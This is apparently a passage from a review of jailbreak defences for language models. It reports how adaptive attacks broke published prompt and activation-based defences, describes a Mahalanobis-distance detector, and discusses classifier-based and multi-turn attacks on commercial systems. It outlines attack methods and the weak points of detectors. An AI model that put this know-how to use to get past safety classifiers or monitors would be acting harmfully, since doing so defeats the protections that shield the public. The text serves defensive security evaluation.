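Watching for repeated failures complements the output classifier well because it works best against attacks that need many attempts. It is less effective against more efficient fuzzers, which need fewer attempts, and does little against templates that an attacker developed on another model, because the failures happened there.

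### Testing against attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from testing a defence against attacks that predate it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests are weak evidence of security, because a real attacker can study the defence and adapt the attack to it. The paper criticises the common practices of replaying a fixed list of old jailbreaks and running a general-purpose attack with little compute.

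"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using attacks adapted to each one. Some attacks used gradients, some used reinforcement learning, and some used a genetic search in which a language model suggested changes, much like the fuzzers described earlier. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in an online competition. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers checked the successes by hand to make sure the attacks had not simply fooled the automatic scoring.

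Three of the 12 defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text and Prompt Sandwiching repeats it after the untrusted text, both to prevent prompt injection. Fixed attacks succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, but the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The third, RPO, adds text optimised to prevent jailbreaks. Adapted attacks beat it on 96% to 98% of HarmBench requests.

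This casts doubt on warnings and SafeEnd, which also rely on added text. Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with the prompt defences and the kinds that worked without them. They did not test SafeEnd, which came later and might do better. But its 4% attack success rate comes from the sort of test that the other prompt defences had also passed.

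#### How much does a broken defence still help?

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker large computing resources to find out whether each defence could be beaten. They did not study how much effort that took. This approach is standard in computer security, where a defence that anyone can break with a day of rented computing doesn't count as secure.

A company may also reasonably care how much effort an attack takes, since a defence that raises the number of queries from 20 to 2,000 gives account monitoring far more chances to detect it. The researchers also attacked each defence separately, whereas a commercial service can run several together. Their results do not imply that an ordinary customer would succeed 90% of the time against such a service.

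A system that combines several layers of defence needs its own adaptive test, because multiplying the attack success rates of the separate layers can underestimate how many attacks get through. If three layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But an adaptive attacker looks for prompts on which all three fail, and those may be much more common than one in 1,000.

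#### JBShield and its replacement

JBShield is a defence that checks a model's activations for signs of harmful content and of a jailbreak attempt. Its developers reported that a gradient-based attack on Llama-3-8B never succeeded, even after some changes meant to weaken the detector. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) used knowledge of the detector to design a stronger attack. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average across five settings, and up to 30.7% of the time when JBShield's separate mitigation step was also active. Recalibrating the detector with more examples did not solve the problem.

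They then built a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification. It measures how closely the model's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers for each prompt. Write $z$ for this list, $\mu$ for the average list over a set of reference prompts, and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers vary together. The detector computes the Mahalanobis distance:

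$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

With only one number, this would be the distance from the average in standard deviations. With 15, it can also detect unusual combinations. If the values for two layers normally rise and fall together, a prompt for which one is high and the other low gets a large distance, even when each value is ordinary on its own. The reference prompts are plain harmless and harmful requests, so the detector needs no examples of jailbreaks.

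The detector had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning that a randomly chosen attack looked more unusual than a randomly chosen legitimate prompt about 99% of the time. The number of false alarms depends on where the developer sets the threshold, so the score alone doesn't determine it.

Derya and Sunar also attacked their own detector, with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. They suggest that the attacker faces a conflict, because suppressing refusal tends to disturb the pattern that the detector checks.

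This is much stronger evidence than JBShield's original zero, but it comes from the people who designed the defence. Derya and Sunar cite work in which other researchers defeated detectors based on the same kind of distance. They also cite an attack with a 100% success rate against both released models of Circuit Breakers, a defence that trains the model to disrupt its own harmful representations. Outside teams need to attack the new detector. All the attacks here require the model's weights, so they are most relevant to open models.

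### What is known about recent commercial systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, concludes that classifiers can now give production-grade protection against universal jailbreaks with acceptable levels of computing use and false alarms. This is the developers' own assessment. The original system, at least, has had the right kind of test. Its paper is subtitled "Defending against Universal Jailbreaks across Thousands of Hours of Red Teaming", and people who spend that long on one system can learn from its refusals and adjust their attacks.

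Stopping universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, is a sensible priority for dangerous subjects, where an attacker needs answers to a series of questions. Achieving a low attack success rate on HarmBench is a different goal, because that rate counts every answer. A system could block all known universal jailbreaks and still answer an occasional harmful question.

Defences look weaker in outside tests of attacks over several turns. Crescendo succeeded on more than half of HarmBench requests against Gemini 2.5 Pro, as did Mastermind against GPT-5. Many of these requests concern milder harms than those companies guard against most heavily, so success rates could be much lower for, say, biological weapons.

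Results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, are a poor guide to models released in 2026. A useful test of a newer system would run many-shot prompts of several lengths and an adaptive fuzzer on the complete service, then repeat both with the classifiers switched off. Only the developer, or an outside team given access by the developer, can do the second part.
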